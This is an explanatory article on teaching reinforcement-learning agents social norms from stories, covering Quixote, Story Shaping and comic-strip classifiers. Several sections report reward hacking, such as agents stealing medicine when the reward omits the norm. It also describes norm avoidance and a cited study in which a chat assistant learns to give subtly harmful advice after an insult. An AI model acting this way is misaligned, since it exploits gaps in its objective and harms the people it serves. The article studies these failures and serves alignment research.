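# Normative priors learned from stories and used to guide reinforcement-learning agents

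## Why researchers turned to stories for norms

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent receives a number called the reward after it acts, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring more reward. The reward usually measures only progress on the task, so an agent can do its task very well while breaking ordinary social norms. Since the mid-2010s, a small group of researchers, most of them at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Kentucky, has tried to teach agents these norms using stories. Some of them built a model, which they call a *normative prior*, that has already learned from stories how people expect others to behave and biases an agent toward such behaviour in tasks the stories never described.

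Their standard example is a trip to the pharmacy. In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl put an agent in a simple simulated town and gave it the job of bringing medicine home. The agent can buy the medicine, which requires asking for it first, or steal it by just picking it up. If each step carries a small penalty, stealing avoids one penalty, so the agent steals. The learning has worked correctly, since the agent found the best solution to the problem its designers specified, but they left out the rule against stealing.

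### How a reward-driven agent learns

At any moment the agent is in some *state*, for instance "in the pharmacy, with money, without medicine". It chooses an *action*, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. Learning means searching for the policy with the largest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less:

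G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards after the first and second actions, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that arriving home with medicine earns 10, that nothing else earns anything, and that γ is 0.9. If the thief's route takes six actions, it is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. The buyer's route takes seven and is worth about 5.3. With no discount and a penalty of 1 per action, the totals are 4 and 3. The numbers are invented, but the thief's route scores higher with any discount or penalty per action, and the two routes tie only when there is neither.

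To find good policies, many methods estimate a *Q-value*, written Q(s, a): the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Q-learning, the method Harrison and colleagues used, keeps one such estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate. It equals the reward the agent just received, plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the new value. Over many trips, the value of arriving home spreads back through the earlier states, until "pick up" has a slightly higher Q-value than "ask" at the pharmacy counter.

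A table of Q-values works for small environments, but researchers use neural networks for larger ones. *Actor-critic* methods use two networks: an actor that proposes actions and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate and less likely to repeat those that turn out worse. The difference between the outcome and the estimate is called the *advantage*, hence the name of a common variant, "advantage actor-critic" (A2C).

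The actor's direct output is a list of raw scores, one per action, called *logits*. A function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)

Two actions with logits of 2 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Unlike probabilities, logits can be negative, which matters when a designer multiplies rewards by a model's output, because a negative multiplier reverses the reward's sign.

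Given a sentence, a *text classifier* also produces logits, which are scores for each of a fixed set of labels, here "normative" and "non-normative". The best classifiers in *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) started from language models such as BERT, which had already learned the general patterns of English from a large body of text. The researchers then trained these models further on labelled sentences from a children's comic strip. Given a sentence about a boy who finishes his chores before he plays, the classifier should return a higher logit for "normative" than for "non-normative".

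Since the classifier reads only sentences, someone has to describe the agent's world in words. That is one reason this research largely uses *text games*, which describe each situation in writing and accept short typed commands such as "go west". The agent sees only the current room and what just happened, so it has to act on partial information. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) used the game *9:05*, in which the player wakes up to a ringing phone and has to get to work. An ordinary agent heads straight for the goal, while a person would probably have breakfast first.

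### What "normative" means

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) define normative behaviour as behaviour that conforms to "expected societal norms and contracts", and non-normative behaviour as behaviour that departs from them. They place the idea within descriptive ethics, which studies what people actually approve of, and treat norms as specific to a given group of people. They consider the terms "ethics", "values" and "morals" too ambiguous to build on.

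The narrower term is practical because researchers can find out whether an act is normative for a group by asking its members. Their answers don't establish whether the act is right. For example, a passenger who refused to follow the seating rules on a segregated bus was behaving non-normatively by the standards of the people who ran the town. A classifier that had learned that town's norms perfectly would label the refusal non-normative, and by those norms it would be correct. Frazier and colleagues accept this consequence. Their classifier reflects Western, specifically American, norms, and they propose retraining it on other material for other societies. Al Nahian and colleagues also disclaim any universal standard, and warn that behaviour that used to be normative may not be so today.

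Norms also cover more than avoiding harm. Al Nahian and colleagues describe a post-office robot that earns reward for each form it stamps. Customers around it need help, but helping them earns nothing. A robot that ignores them breaks no law, but people would find the same behavior odd in a human clerk. The researchers therefore separate the *task reward*, which comes from the environment and doesn't depend on norms, from a second signal about how normative an action is. The task designer can then specify the task's goals without having to think of every courtesy.

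### The case for stories

Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, start from the premise that programmers cannot list human values exhaustively, so a machine will have to learn them. Frazier and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that an open world contains infinitely many undesirable outcomes. An agent can obey every listed rule and still defeat the rules' purpose.

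The established alternative was to have people demonstrate good behaviour for the agent to imitate, which takes a lot of effort. Harrison and colleagues point out that demonstrations are typically complete runs through the agent's own environment, so the demonstrator has to know that environment. Physical demonstrations can also be hard for elderly or disabled people to give. Frazier and colleagues add that lessons from a demonstration often fail to generalise beyond its setting, and that an agent learning on the job may do harm before it has seen enough. The objection most relevant to norms is that many of them tell people *not* to do something, which is hard to demonstrate. For example, a video of a customer paying at the counter doesn't show that robbery was possible or that it was forbidden.

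Stories seem a better source of norms because people can tell them without training and vast numbers already exist. They show bad conduct as well as good, and the bad conduct is often a villain's. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, adds that written stories can state what characters think, which an observer of behaviour can't see. Riedl writes that the collected fiction of humanity's cultures is available to computers, although no user manual for humanity is, and that protagonists in this fiction enact the values of their culture. Riedl calls teaching machines this way "machine enculturation".

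All of this rests on the hypothesis, stated by Riedl and Harrison, that a system able to read and understand stories can learn the values tacitly held by the culture that produced them. This requires both that stories contain those values and that a program can separate them from everything else in the stories.

Riedl concedes that writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know, and that they tell stories about the unusual. A news report of a bank robbery gives the details that set it apart from other robberies, so a program that read a thousand such reports might never learn what the robberies have in common. A story about a surprise can imply what people would normally expect, but only to a reader who already has some common sense. Riedl's practical remedies are children's books, which often explain ordinary situations, and crowdsourcing, where researchers pay people online to write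 down how a situation typically goes. Even typical accounts may not describe sophisticated behaviour in enough detail. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) gives driving a car as an example.

Stories may also not contain values in the form the hypothesis needs. *Beware Covert War Morality Tales*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the view that the battle of good against evil for society's moral future belongs to modern mass culture and is absent from old folktales and epics. On this view, individual folktales may praise honesty or hospitality, but no one in them fights for values, and the tales disagree with one another about conduct. If that is right, a program trained on a culture's stories may learn the conventions of a genre instead of the culture's values. However, *Story Morals* (Hobson, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents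 methods for extracting morals with large language models from folktales, novels, films, news and personal posts, which makes the extraction half of the hypothesis much more plausible than it was in 2016. But the extracted morals reflect authors' beliefs, and it remains to be shown that their society shares them. The gap between author and society is smallest for stories that adults wrote to teach children how to behave, which may be why the classifier work began there.

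### Two designs, and two places to intervene

One of the two ways researchers have tried to use stories to guide behaviour is to reward an agent for matching a plot. Quixote, Riedl and Harrison's 2016 system, rewards the agent when its actions follow a sequence of events found in crowdsourced stories about the same task. Story Shaping, a later system by Peng and colleagues, needs only one example story. It breaks the story into simple facts such as "you drink coffee" and gives the agent extra reward whenever it makes one of them true in the game.

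In the other design, a classifier trained on stories scores the agent's actions one at a time, as in the work of Frazier, Al Nahian and their colleagues. The agent then learns which actions people generally approve of, without following a plot.

The two designs rest on different assumptions about how far norms carry over to new tasks. Plot matching can capture the order of events (ask, pay, leave), but it requires a story about roughly the task at hand. A classifier needs no such story, and in principle one trained on stories about playgrounds could score actions in a bank robbery. But Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier processes a single sentence without the preceding context, which matters because walking out with the medicine is acceptable only if you have paid for it.

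A second choice is where to apply the signal. *Reward shaping* changes the reward the agent learns from, so that it prefers other actions. In the pharmacy, a bonus for buying works if it outweighs the reward lost by taking the extra step. The term also often refers to a more cautious technique, which adds a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to every state. Over a whole episode these bonuses largely cancel, and if Φ is zero at the end, what remains depends only on where the agent started. The agent may learn faster this way. RBC Borealis, a bank's AI research institute, notes that the technique is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Shaping for norms must deliberately give up that guarantee, because the best policy under the original reward is to steal.

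*Policy shaping* leaves the reward unchanged and uses outside advice to adjust the agent's probability of choosing each action. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) introduced it as a way to use feedback from human trainers. Earlier methods had converted this feedback into rewards, whereas policy shaping treats it as direct information about which action is right. A simple version multiplies the agent's probability for each action by the adviser's. If the agent would steal with probability 0.6 and buy with probability 0.4, and the adviser gives 0.2 to stealing and 0.8 to buying, the products are 0.12 and 0.32. Once these are rescaled to sum to one, the agent buys about 73% of the time. Al Nahian and colleagues replaced the human adviser with a classifier trained on stories.

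Researchers looked beyond reward shaping because task rewards and normative rewards may be on different scales, and their sum is hard to tune. The agent may pursue one and neglect the other, or settle on a compromise that neither follows the norms nor completes the task. Policy shaping avoids adding the two together, but someone must still decide how strongly the normative advice should influence the agent, and mistaken advice directly distorts its choice of action.

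### From 2012 to 2026

This research began in 2012 and 2013, when Boyang Li, Mark Riedl and colleagues at Georgia Tech worked out how to merge many crowdsourced accounts of an everyday situation into one map of its possible plots. They wanted to generate stories. In 2016, Riedl and Harrison turned such plots into rewards with Quixote, which Georgia Tech's press release (2016) called "a primitive first step" toward general moral reasoning in AI. The classifier followed in 2019, and in 2021 Al Nahian and colleagues used it to steer agents through three small text worlds. Around the same time, other researchers built a benchmark of 25 full-length text games annotated for moral content. Peng and colleagues returned to plot matching in 2023. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) added pictures to the comic-strip data and labeled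 the principle at stake in each scene.

By then alignment research focused mainly on language models, and researchers began to study how stories affect those models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models score better on alignment tests when their initial training data include more positive writing about AI. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) shows that a chat assistant can pick up traits from the human characters in stories it trains on, including a habit of giving subtly harmful advice after an insult.

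## Turning crowdsourced plots into a reward function

Quixote, the plot-matching system behind the pharmacy example, turns a collection of stories about one task into a reward function for that task. An ordinary learning algorithm then uses the reward function to train the agent. Most of Quixote's failures occur when a person or program has to match the agent's actions to story events.

### From stories to a plot graph

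Scheherazade, a system that predates Quixote, handles the first half of the process. Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl introduced it in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*. It builds an interactive story about any topic from crowdsourced accounts of that topic, and Quixote uses its output.

Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012) explain in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* how they gathered such accounts. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, about $0.60 a story to write about a given situation, such as eating at a fast-food restaurant. Workers had to call every character by name, describe one activity per sentence, use one verb per sentence and avoid conditionals. These rules produced sentences simple enough for a program of 2012 to parse ("John stands in line. John orders food."). The researchers collected 30 fast-food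 stories with an average of 7.6 steps, and 68 stories about taking a date to the movies with an average of 11 steps.

Workers describe the same step in different words, so the program groups similar sentences into clusters and treats each cluster as one event. It compares sentences by their grammar (who does what to what) and by how close their words are in WordNet, a database of word meanings. It also compares how far into the story each sentence comes, because waiting in line for tickets is a different event from waiting in line for popcorn. It discards sentences that fit no cluster. When the researchers checked the fast-food clusters against their own sorting, precision was 0.88 and recall 0.69. Sentences that the program grouped usually belonged together, but it often failed to group sentences that described the same event. The movie-date stories used looser language, and the figures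 fell to 0.84 and 0.59.

Next the program learns the order of events. Suppose n stories contain both event A and event B, and k of them put A first. The program computes

confidence = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i stories out of n. This is roughly the chance that n coin tosses would favour A no more strongly than the stories do. If the confidence is above a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at about 0.7, the program concludes that A comes before B. With ten stories, a split of six to four gives 0.83 and the program accepts the order. An even split gives 0.62 and the pair stays unordered. A repair step then restores some rejected orderings where they bring the spacing of events closer to the spacing in the stories.

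To test the movie-date result, the researchers asked other workers which of two events would more likely come first. The workers agreed with the program 70% of the time when it had placed one event directly before the other, and 90% of the time on such pairs where they mostly agreed among themselves. They agreed only 28% of the time when it had left the two events unordered. The learned order is therefore fairly reliable where it exists, but it leaves out some order that people expect. The wording of the question may partly explain the low agreement on unordered pairs, since one order can be more likely even when both are possible.

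The 2012 method also couldn't recognize when events were alternatives, so its fast-food script had customers at the drive-through window and at a table in the same visit. Later versions fixed this. In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) define the finished *plot graph* as a set of events, precedence relations and mutual exclusions, sometimes with a list of optional events. A precedence relation x → y means that x must happen at some point before y. A mutual exclusion means that two events never occur in the same story. Any sequence that respects these constraints is a legal plot, including many that no worker wrote. The recombined plots seem to make sense to readers. *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* reports that the system's stories about a previously unknown topic were comparable in quality to simple stories by untrained people.

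### Keeping the agent's place in the story

Quixote writes out the legal plots and merges them into a *trajectory tree*. Plots that begin with the same events share a path until their events differ, where the tree branches. Each path from root to leaf is one acceptable plot, and each node represents an event together with all the events before it.

The agent begins at the root. If its action matches one of the events directly below its current node, it earns a reward and moves down to that event. Any other action costs 1:

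R(s, n, a) = b · w  if action a matches a child of node n
R(s, n, a) = −1  otherwise

Here s is the state of the world, n is the agent's place in the tree, b is a base reward and w is a weight. In the pharmacy experiments, w is the event's importance, the share of stories that contain it. Harrison and colleagues know of no general way to choose b, so they picked a value that worked for each environment.

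Including n, the agent's place in the story, in the state is important because Q-learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). In stories, whether an action is acceptable often depends on what happened earlier. Leaving with the medicine, for example, is acceptable only after paying. Without n, the agent could also collect the same reward repeatedly. If entering the bank is a story event that earns 10, the agent could enter, lose 1 by leaving, and enter again, gaining 9 every two actions until the episode ends, with no reason to go home. With the tree, entering the bank moves the agent to a node where the next event is something else, so going back in only loses it another 1.

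The agent has to learn what to do in each combination of world state and tree node, so the learning problem grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Harrison and colleagues accept this because training happens offline and only once per environment.

Other researchers call the same device a *reward machine*. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as memory sufficient to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one. In the paper's running example, an agent earns a reward at a marketplace only if it has already collected gold or platinum, and the machine records which one it has collected. A trajectory tree is in effect a reward machine that never returns to an earlier state.

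The stories don't have to include every step. A story might go straight from "leave house" to "go to bank", while the agent has to cross a grid square by square. Q-learning finds the steps in between. The agent also doesn't have to reproduce every plot. Harrison and Riedl treat the tree as a space of acceptable behaviour, within which the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward in its environment.

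### Pharmacy World

The first test was Pharmacy World, a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home strong drugs, or weak drugs if it can't get strong ones. Buying strong drugs requires money and a prescription, and each medical examination fails a quarter of the time. The agent can steal the money as well as the drugs.

For this test, Harrison and colleagues wrote the plot graph by hand instead of crowdsourcing it. The graph gave 213 stories and a tree of 827 nodes, which they also matched to the agent's actions by hand. The experiment therefore shows what the reward and the learning can do when the story data are perfect. The base reward was 10, all other steps received a reward of −1, rewards were not discounted, and training ran for 200,000 episodes.

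The trained agent didn't steal. It took one of three routes, all of which were in the tree. In the first, it went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money at the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the examination at the clinic failed, it went to the bank anyway and then tried the doctor's office. If that failed as well, which should happen about one time in sixteen, it bought the weak drugs.

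The researchers then asked 83 people to watch pairs of replays and say which agent acted more like a human. The two rivals were a baseline agent, rewarded only for getting home with either drug, and an agent the researchers scripted from how three human players had handled the same errand.

| Quixote compared with | Quixote more humanlike | Rival more humanlike | Equal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
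| Baseline agent | 74 | 20 | 14 | 108 |
| Human-derived agent | 14 | 42 | 35 | 91 |

The win over the baseline is large, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to norms. The baseline did not discount future rewards, and Harrison and colleagues mention no per-step penalty for it. If there was none, every route home earned the same total reward, so nothing discouraged the baseline from wandering. Viewers may have been reacting to its wandering as much as to its stealing.

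Quixote lost to the human-derived agent because of the order in which it ran its errands, not because of theft. When the first examination succeeded, the two agents behaved identically, and people rated them equal in 21 of 33 judgements. The other 12 judgements found a difference, which gives some idea of the noise. When the examination failed, the human-derived agent kept trying to get a prescription before it did anything else. Quixote ran its other errand on the way, which was efficient but looked odd to people. The stories permitted both orders, and the reward did not favour the one a person would choose.

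### How stealing came back

Matching every event to an action by hand isn't realistic for a system meant for non-programmers, so Harrison and colleagues also tested what happens when the matching is faulty. They started by deleting one event at a time from the tree, as if no action had been found for it. The agent went back to stealing when the deleted event was "withdraw money", "buy strong drugs" or "buy weak drugs", but still behaved acceptably after every other deletion.

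Removing any of these three events from the tree opens a shortcut for the agent. Without "buy strong drugs", for example, it can pick the drugs up off the counter without paying. Removing "go to bank" opens no shortcut, because the agent still has to go there to get the money.

The table uses the full base reward of 10, and the weights in its last row are invented. Buying starts with a request, which incurs a penalty of 1 because it isn't a story event.

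| Situation | Ask, then buy | Take | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only buying matches "buy" | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 | buys |
| "Buy" is missing from the tree | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 | steals |
| Buying and taking both match "buy" | −1 + 10 = 9 | 10 | steals |
| Both match, with weights 0.9 and 0.7 | −1 + 9 = 8 | 7 | buys |

When both actions match the event, the agent buys only if R(buy) − R(take) > 1. If the designer scales a base reward of 10 by how well each action matches the event, the condition becomes 10 × (w_buy − w_take) > 1, so w_buy must exceed w_take by more than 0.1. With a base reward of 2, the gap would have to be more than 0.5.

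The case where both actions match came up in a further experiment, in which the researchers matched story events to actions automatically with word2vec. This method turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The program averaged the vectors of the words in each story event and in each action's label. It then measured the cosine of the angle between the two averages, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, and accepted any pair above a threshold. "Go to pharmacy" matched both going inside the pharmacy and going outside it, which did no harm because the agent can never do both from the same place. But "buy strong drugs" matched both "purchase strong drugs" and "pick up strong drugs", and the agent stole unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra step.

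The program's mistake isn't surprising, because averaging weights every word equally and only the verb distinguishes the customer from the thief. If all word vectors had length one and those for different words were orthogonal, "buy strong drugs" and "pick up strong drugs" would have a cosine of 2/√12, or about 0.58, from the two shared words alone.

Harrison and colleagues conclude that wherever an action has a socially unacceptable alternative, the designer has to tune the rewards precisely. This is a serious concession, because the designer then has to know which available shortcuts people would object to, and the stories were supposed to make listing them unnecessary.

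### Robbery World

For the next test, Harrison and colleagues used 60 real stories that Mechanical Turk workers had written about how a bank robbery would go, with a robber named John and a teller named Sally. In one story, John shows Sally a gun and demands the money, Sally hands it over and calls the police after he leaves, and John is convicted. After cleaning, the stories yielded about 350,000 plots, most of them small variations in the order of the same events.

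The environment, Robbery World, has 97 actions divided among John, Sally and the police, and one policy chooses for all of them. An episode ends when John gets away with the money, is arrested or dies. The researchers first tried two reward functions that did not use the stories. When any ending earned the reward, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he had taken anything. When only John's escape with the money earned it, he walked in, opened the register, took the money and left without interacting with anyone. Both sequences were efficient, but neither resembled any robbery in the stories.

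With Quixote, a program matched events to actions much as in Pharmacy World. An event is now a cluster of sentences, so the program compares the action's label with each sentence and takes the average:

sim(E, A) = (1/n_E) Σ cos(e, A)

E is the event, n_E is the number of sentences in it, e is the vector of one sentence and A is the vector of the action's label. The researchers summed the word vectors this time instead of averaging them as before, but the result is the same because a cosine depends only on direction. The base reward of 2 was weighted by the similarity, and other actions again received a penalty of 1. If no action matched an event, the program deleted that event from every plot, so the threshold determines how much of the story material remains.

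| Threshold | Plots left | Tree nodes | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery in which the police never appear |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Close to the result with hand-made matches |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John shows Sally his gun to complete many different events |

At a threshold of 0.8, the police are missing because the program found no match between their actions and the events that involve them. At 0.6, it accepts false matches. For example, no action in the game means "John sees Sally", so the program assigned that event to whatever actions scored above the threshold.

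Harrison and colleagues report that every policy Quixote learned was *consistent*, meaning that its best sequence of actions corresponds to a plot in the training corpus. This is weaker than it sounds because the corpus is only what remains after the matching, and the same matching determines which actions count as which events. A robbery without police passes at 0.8 because the remaining plots have no police in them, and the strange behaviour with the gun passes at 0.6 because the matching treats those actions as the story's events. The measure can therefore show that the agent follows its tree without showing that the tree is any good. The researchers themselves say that people would probably find the behaviour at 0.6 unnatural.

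### Typical conduct and approved conduct

When the researchers matched every event by hand, Quixote worked as designed, and John robbed the bank the way people expect a robbery to happen. According to Georgia Tech's announcement, the system earns reward "whenever it acts like the protagonist in a story", and the protagonist in these stories is an armed robber.

The researchers wanted believable game characters in Robbery World and got them, so this isn't a bug. But it shows that a plot graph records what usually happens in a situation, not whether anyone approves of it. In the movie-date stories, some workers wrote that Sally slaps John. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues report in *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd* that the program left the slap out of the graph because its cluster contained too few sentences. An equally rare act of kindness would have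 been left out too. Quixote relies on frequency even more, because it weights each event by the share of stories that mention it.

In Pharmacy World, typical and approved conduct happen to be the same. People who describe a trip to the pharmacy don't describe shoplifting, and here the researchers wrote the plots themselves. For everyday errands, it is reasonable to assume that the common way is also the accepted way. That assumption is less reliable where many people do something they wouldn't defend, such as speeding on the way to work, or where admirable conduct is rare.

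The method also has no way to express a prohibition. The reward formula gives theft a penalty of 1, the same as walking one square across the grid. The agent normally avoids stealing only because it would miss the reward for buying, which is why deleting a single event was enough to bring the stealing back. Pushing past other customers, which no story mentions, would be penalized no more than a harmless step.

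### Story Shaping

Story Shaping, the single-story system by Peng and colleagues, compares two *knowledge graphs* instead of using the trajectory tree. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts in the form ⟨subject, relation, object⟩.

One graph comes from the story. A language model trained to label who did what to whom turns "I drink coffee in the kitchen" into ⟨you, DRINK, coffee⟩ and ⟨you, in, kitchen⟩. It sorts verbs into standard classes, so different verbs with similar meanings can produce the same relation. The other graph describes the game, and the agent builds it while playing. After each step a second language model reads the game's text and answers questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?", and the answers become new facts. The agent then learns from a combined reward:

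r′ = r + α·rˢ + β·rᵉ

The term r is the ordinary game score. The story reward rˢ is a constant multiplied by the number of new facts that also appear in the story's graph. The exploration reward rᵉ is given for new facts of any kind, and α and β set the strength of each term. Because a fact counts only when it is new in the current round of play, the agent can't keep collecting reward by drinking coffee over and over, a problem that Quixote needed the trajectory tree to prevent.

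Peng and colleagues deliberately left out the order of events. A story may skip steps or describe things the game doesn't allow, so they let the agent find out by trial and error which orders work. This is fine for breakfast and a shower, but it is a real loss for a norm such as paying before you leave a shop. Trial and error reveals only what the game permits, and if the shop is badly guarded, the agent can leave before paying. Like Quixote, the system also rewards only what the story contains and never penalises anything.

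The main experiment used three text games. The player has to get to work in *9:05*, buy clothes at a mall in *Shopping*, and get medicine while ill in *See Doctor*. The baseline was Q*BERT, an existing agent for text games. The shaped agent added Story Shaping and a short story written by a person to this baseline. Each agent played 20 test games.

| Game | Agent | Games won | Average steps | Commonsense score |
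|---|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | Shaped | 100% | 16.30 | 3.90 of 4 |
| *9:05* | Baseline | 100% | 7.25 | 0.40 of 4 |
| *Shopping* | Shaped | 100% | 12.35 | 3.70 of 4 |
| *Shopping* | Baseline | 100% | 6.30 | 0.90 of 4 |
| *See Doctor* | Shaped | 95% | 19.15 | 6.70 of 8 |
| *See Doctor* | Baseline | 95% | 14.30 | 0.70 of 8 |

The shaped agent took longer but won just as often, so the story reward didn't keep it from completing the task. The commonsense score is harder to interpret because it rewards actions that the stories mention. The story for *9:05* mentions a Pop-Tart breakfast and a shower, and the score gives two points for eating the Pop-Tart and two for using the shower. The story for *Shopping* mentions getting a coupon and trying on the clothes, and the score rewards both. *See Doctor* works the same way. The score therefore shows that the agent followed its story, and an agent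 with different but equally sensible habits would have scored zero.

Human judgements are better evidence. Peng and colleagues showed pairs of transcripts to 30 people, most of whom didn't know text games, and asked which transcript showed more common sense and awareness of social norms. In *9:05*, 64% chose the shaped agent and 9% the baseline, with the rest undecided. The split was 67% to 8% in *Shopping* and 54% to 23% in *See Doctor*, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. The samples are small, and Peng and colleagues say only that at least ten people judged each pair. People had no clear favourite when asked which agent's actions were easier to understand, and some preferred the baseline because its route was shorter.

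In the published *Shopping* transcript, the baseline agent gives money to the staff and buys the clothes, just as the shaped agent does, but doesn't examine them or try them on first. Skipping those steps isn't an offence, and neither is skipping breakfast. These games mostly test whether an agent follows a human routine, and they provide little evidence about whether a story can stop it from doing something people would condemn.

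A second experiment comes closer to that question, though some of its stories show theft and killing. Peng and colleagues wrote four short stories for LIGHT, a fantasy text world, each about a different character on the way to a meadow. The adventurer arms himself and raids a dungeon. The bum picks up the donations in the town square. The thief takes gold bars from a manor and a sack of gold from the sermon hall, and the thug kills a watchmaker who cheated him. Agents trained on these stories reached the meadow in every test game. Given a persona and two transcripts, people picked the agent trained on that persona's story 58% of the time for the thief, 62.5% for the adventurer, 65% for the bum and 73% for the thug. Some of the others said they couldn't tell.

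Story Shaping repeats the Robbery World approach with one story instead of 60. Depending on the story, the same formula produces a character who takes a morning shower or one who kills for revenge, and people recognised the killer most often. The method succeeds at directing game characters, but as a source of norms it can only be as good as the person who picks the story.

A language model can also write the story. In a last experiment, the researchers gave ChatGPT a game's opening scene and goal, and used its answer as the story. ChatGPT had never seen the games, so it mentioned a cup of coffee that isn't in *9:05* and a directory of shops that isn't in *Shopping*. The agents still finished every game. People again saw more common sense in the shaped agent, by 71% to 14% in *9:05* and 62.5% to 25% in *Shopping*. A fact that can't come true in the game earns no reward, so inaccurate stories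 do less harm in Story Shaping than in Quixote, at least in games without a tempting shortcut. The only moral filtering came from ChatGPT rather than the reward formula. ChatGPT refused to write the thug's story because of the violence, but it did work out a route to the gold for the thief.

### Rewards written by language models

By 2026, language models could do most of the steps for which Quixote had relied on word vectors and hand-tuning. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes several systems that write reward functions as program code. Text2Reward starts from a goal in plain language and has a person in the loop, and Eureka adds an evolutionary search that improves the code automatically. The paper proposes splitting a task into short subtasks and rewarding each stage, on the grounds that a single reward function for a whole complex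 task is hard to write. Quixote's tree similarly divides a task into story events, each of which serves as a small goal.

*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) presents the modern system most similar to the tree. A language model turns a task description into a reward machine. A vision-language model, which can interpret images, then uses the agent's surroundings to identify which of the machine's events have happened. It also estimates how close the agent is to the next event, so the agent earns some reward for partial progress. In tests on grid navigation, robotic manipulation and collecting objects in a 3D world, the system completed tasks more often than earlier reward methods built on vision-language models. A model that processes the scene visually should also be much less likely to confuse paying with picking up than a cosine of averaged word vectors, although these tests measured task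 success and not conduct.

All of these systems start from a description of the task, written by someone who knows what they want. A story adds the things its author did without thinking to mention them as requirements. If the description of the pharmacy errand omits the rule against stealing, the reward will contain it only if the language model adds it unasked. An unrelated line of research also combines stories and rewards, but aims to make language models write better fiction. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge stories and uses its judgements as the reward. *StoryAlign* (2026) also concerns reward models for story generation, and neither paper addresses how an agent should behave.

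*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis, addresses prohibitions directly. Its agent pursues the task reward, while a separate supervisor, inspired by Jiminy Cricket, holds explicit norms and enforces them through formal argumentation, a logic for weighing reasons against each other. The thesis also derives norms from data, whereas much earlier work assumed that someone would supply them. An explicit norm can forbid theft outright, which neither a trajectory tree nor a story graph can do. But an agent that maximises reward has an incentive to arrange its circumstances so that a norm no longer applies to it, as lawyers see people do with legal rules. The thesis calls this *norm avoidance*, defines it formally, and looks for it in standard test environments.

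## Story collections as training data: what they teach and leave out

A classifier that judges single acts needs descriptions of things people do, each labelled as normative or non-normative. Ordinary stories contain plenty of these descriptions but almost never the labels because, as Frazier and colleagues point out, authors assume that readers already know the norms. A novelist whose character reads someone else's letters won't stop to add that this is wrong. Someone has to supply the labels, and the main story collections differ in who did so and how.

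### A comic strip with built-in labels

*Goofus and Gallant* is a comic strip that has appeared in American children's magazines since the 1940s. Each strip shows two boys in an everyday situation that a young child might face. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so Frazier and colleagues could label the panels automatically, with Gallant's actions as normative and Goofus's as non-normative. The labels therefore reflect the judgments of the magazine's editors, who wanted to teach their readers.

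The researchers used only Goofus & Gallant strips from 1995 to 2017, because ideas of good manners have changed a lot since the 1940s. This gave them 1,387 short texts. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) added 819 images, all from 2001 or later because the older pictures were of lower quality. The researchers also replaced the boys' names with pronouns, because a classifier could otherwise have scored perfectly just by looking for the word "Goofus" and learned nothing it could apply to other texts.

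This corpus is very small for machine learning. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that its quality makes up for its size, because each strip teaches one specific lesson. Larger collections often come from online forums, whose biases they inherit, or from crowd workers with no expertise in teaching norms.

The labelling rule, though, attaches the label to the boy instead of the act, which works only because neither boy ever acts out of character. Most fiction isn't like that. Any rule that approves of whatever the main character does would fail on a detective who lies to a suspect, or on the armed robber at the centre of the Robbery World stories. Stories constantly depict wrongdoing without endorsing it, and usually leave it to the reader to notice. The rule works on the comic because the comic is unusually simple, so its success there doesn't show that a program could find the same labels in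 a novel.

### Naming the principle behind each act

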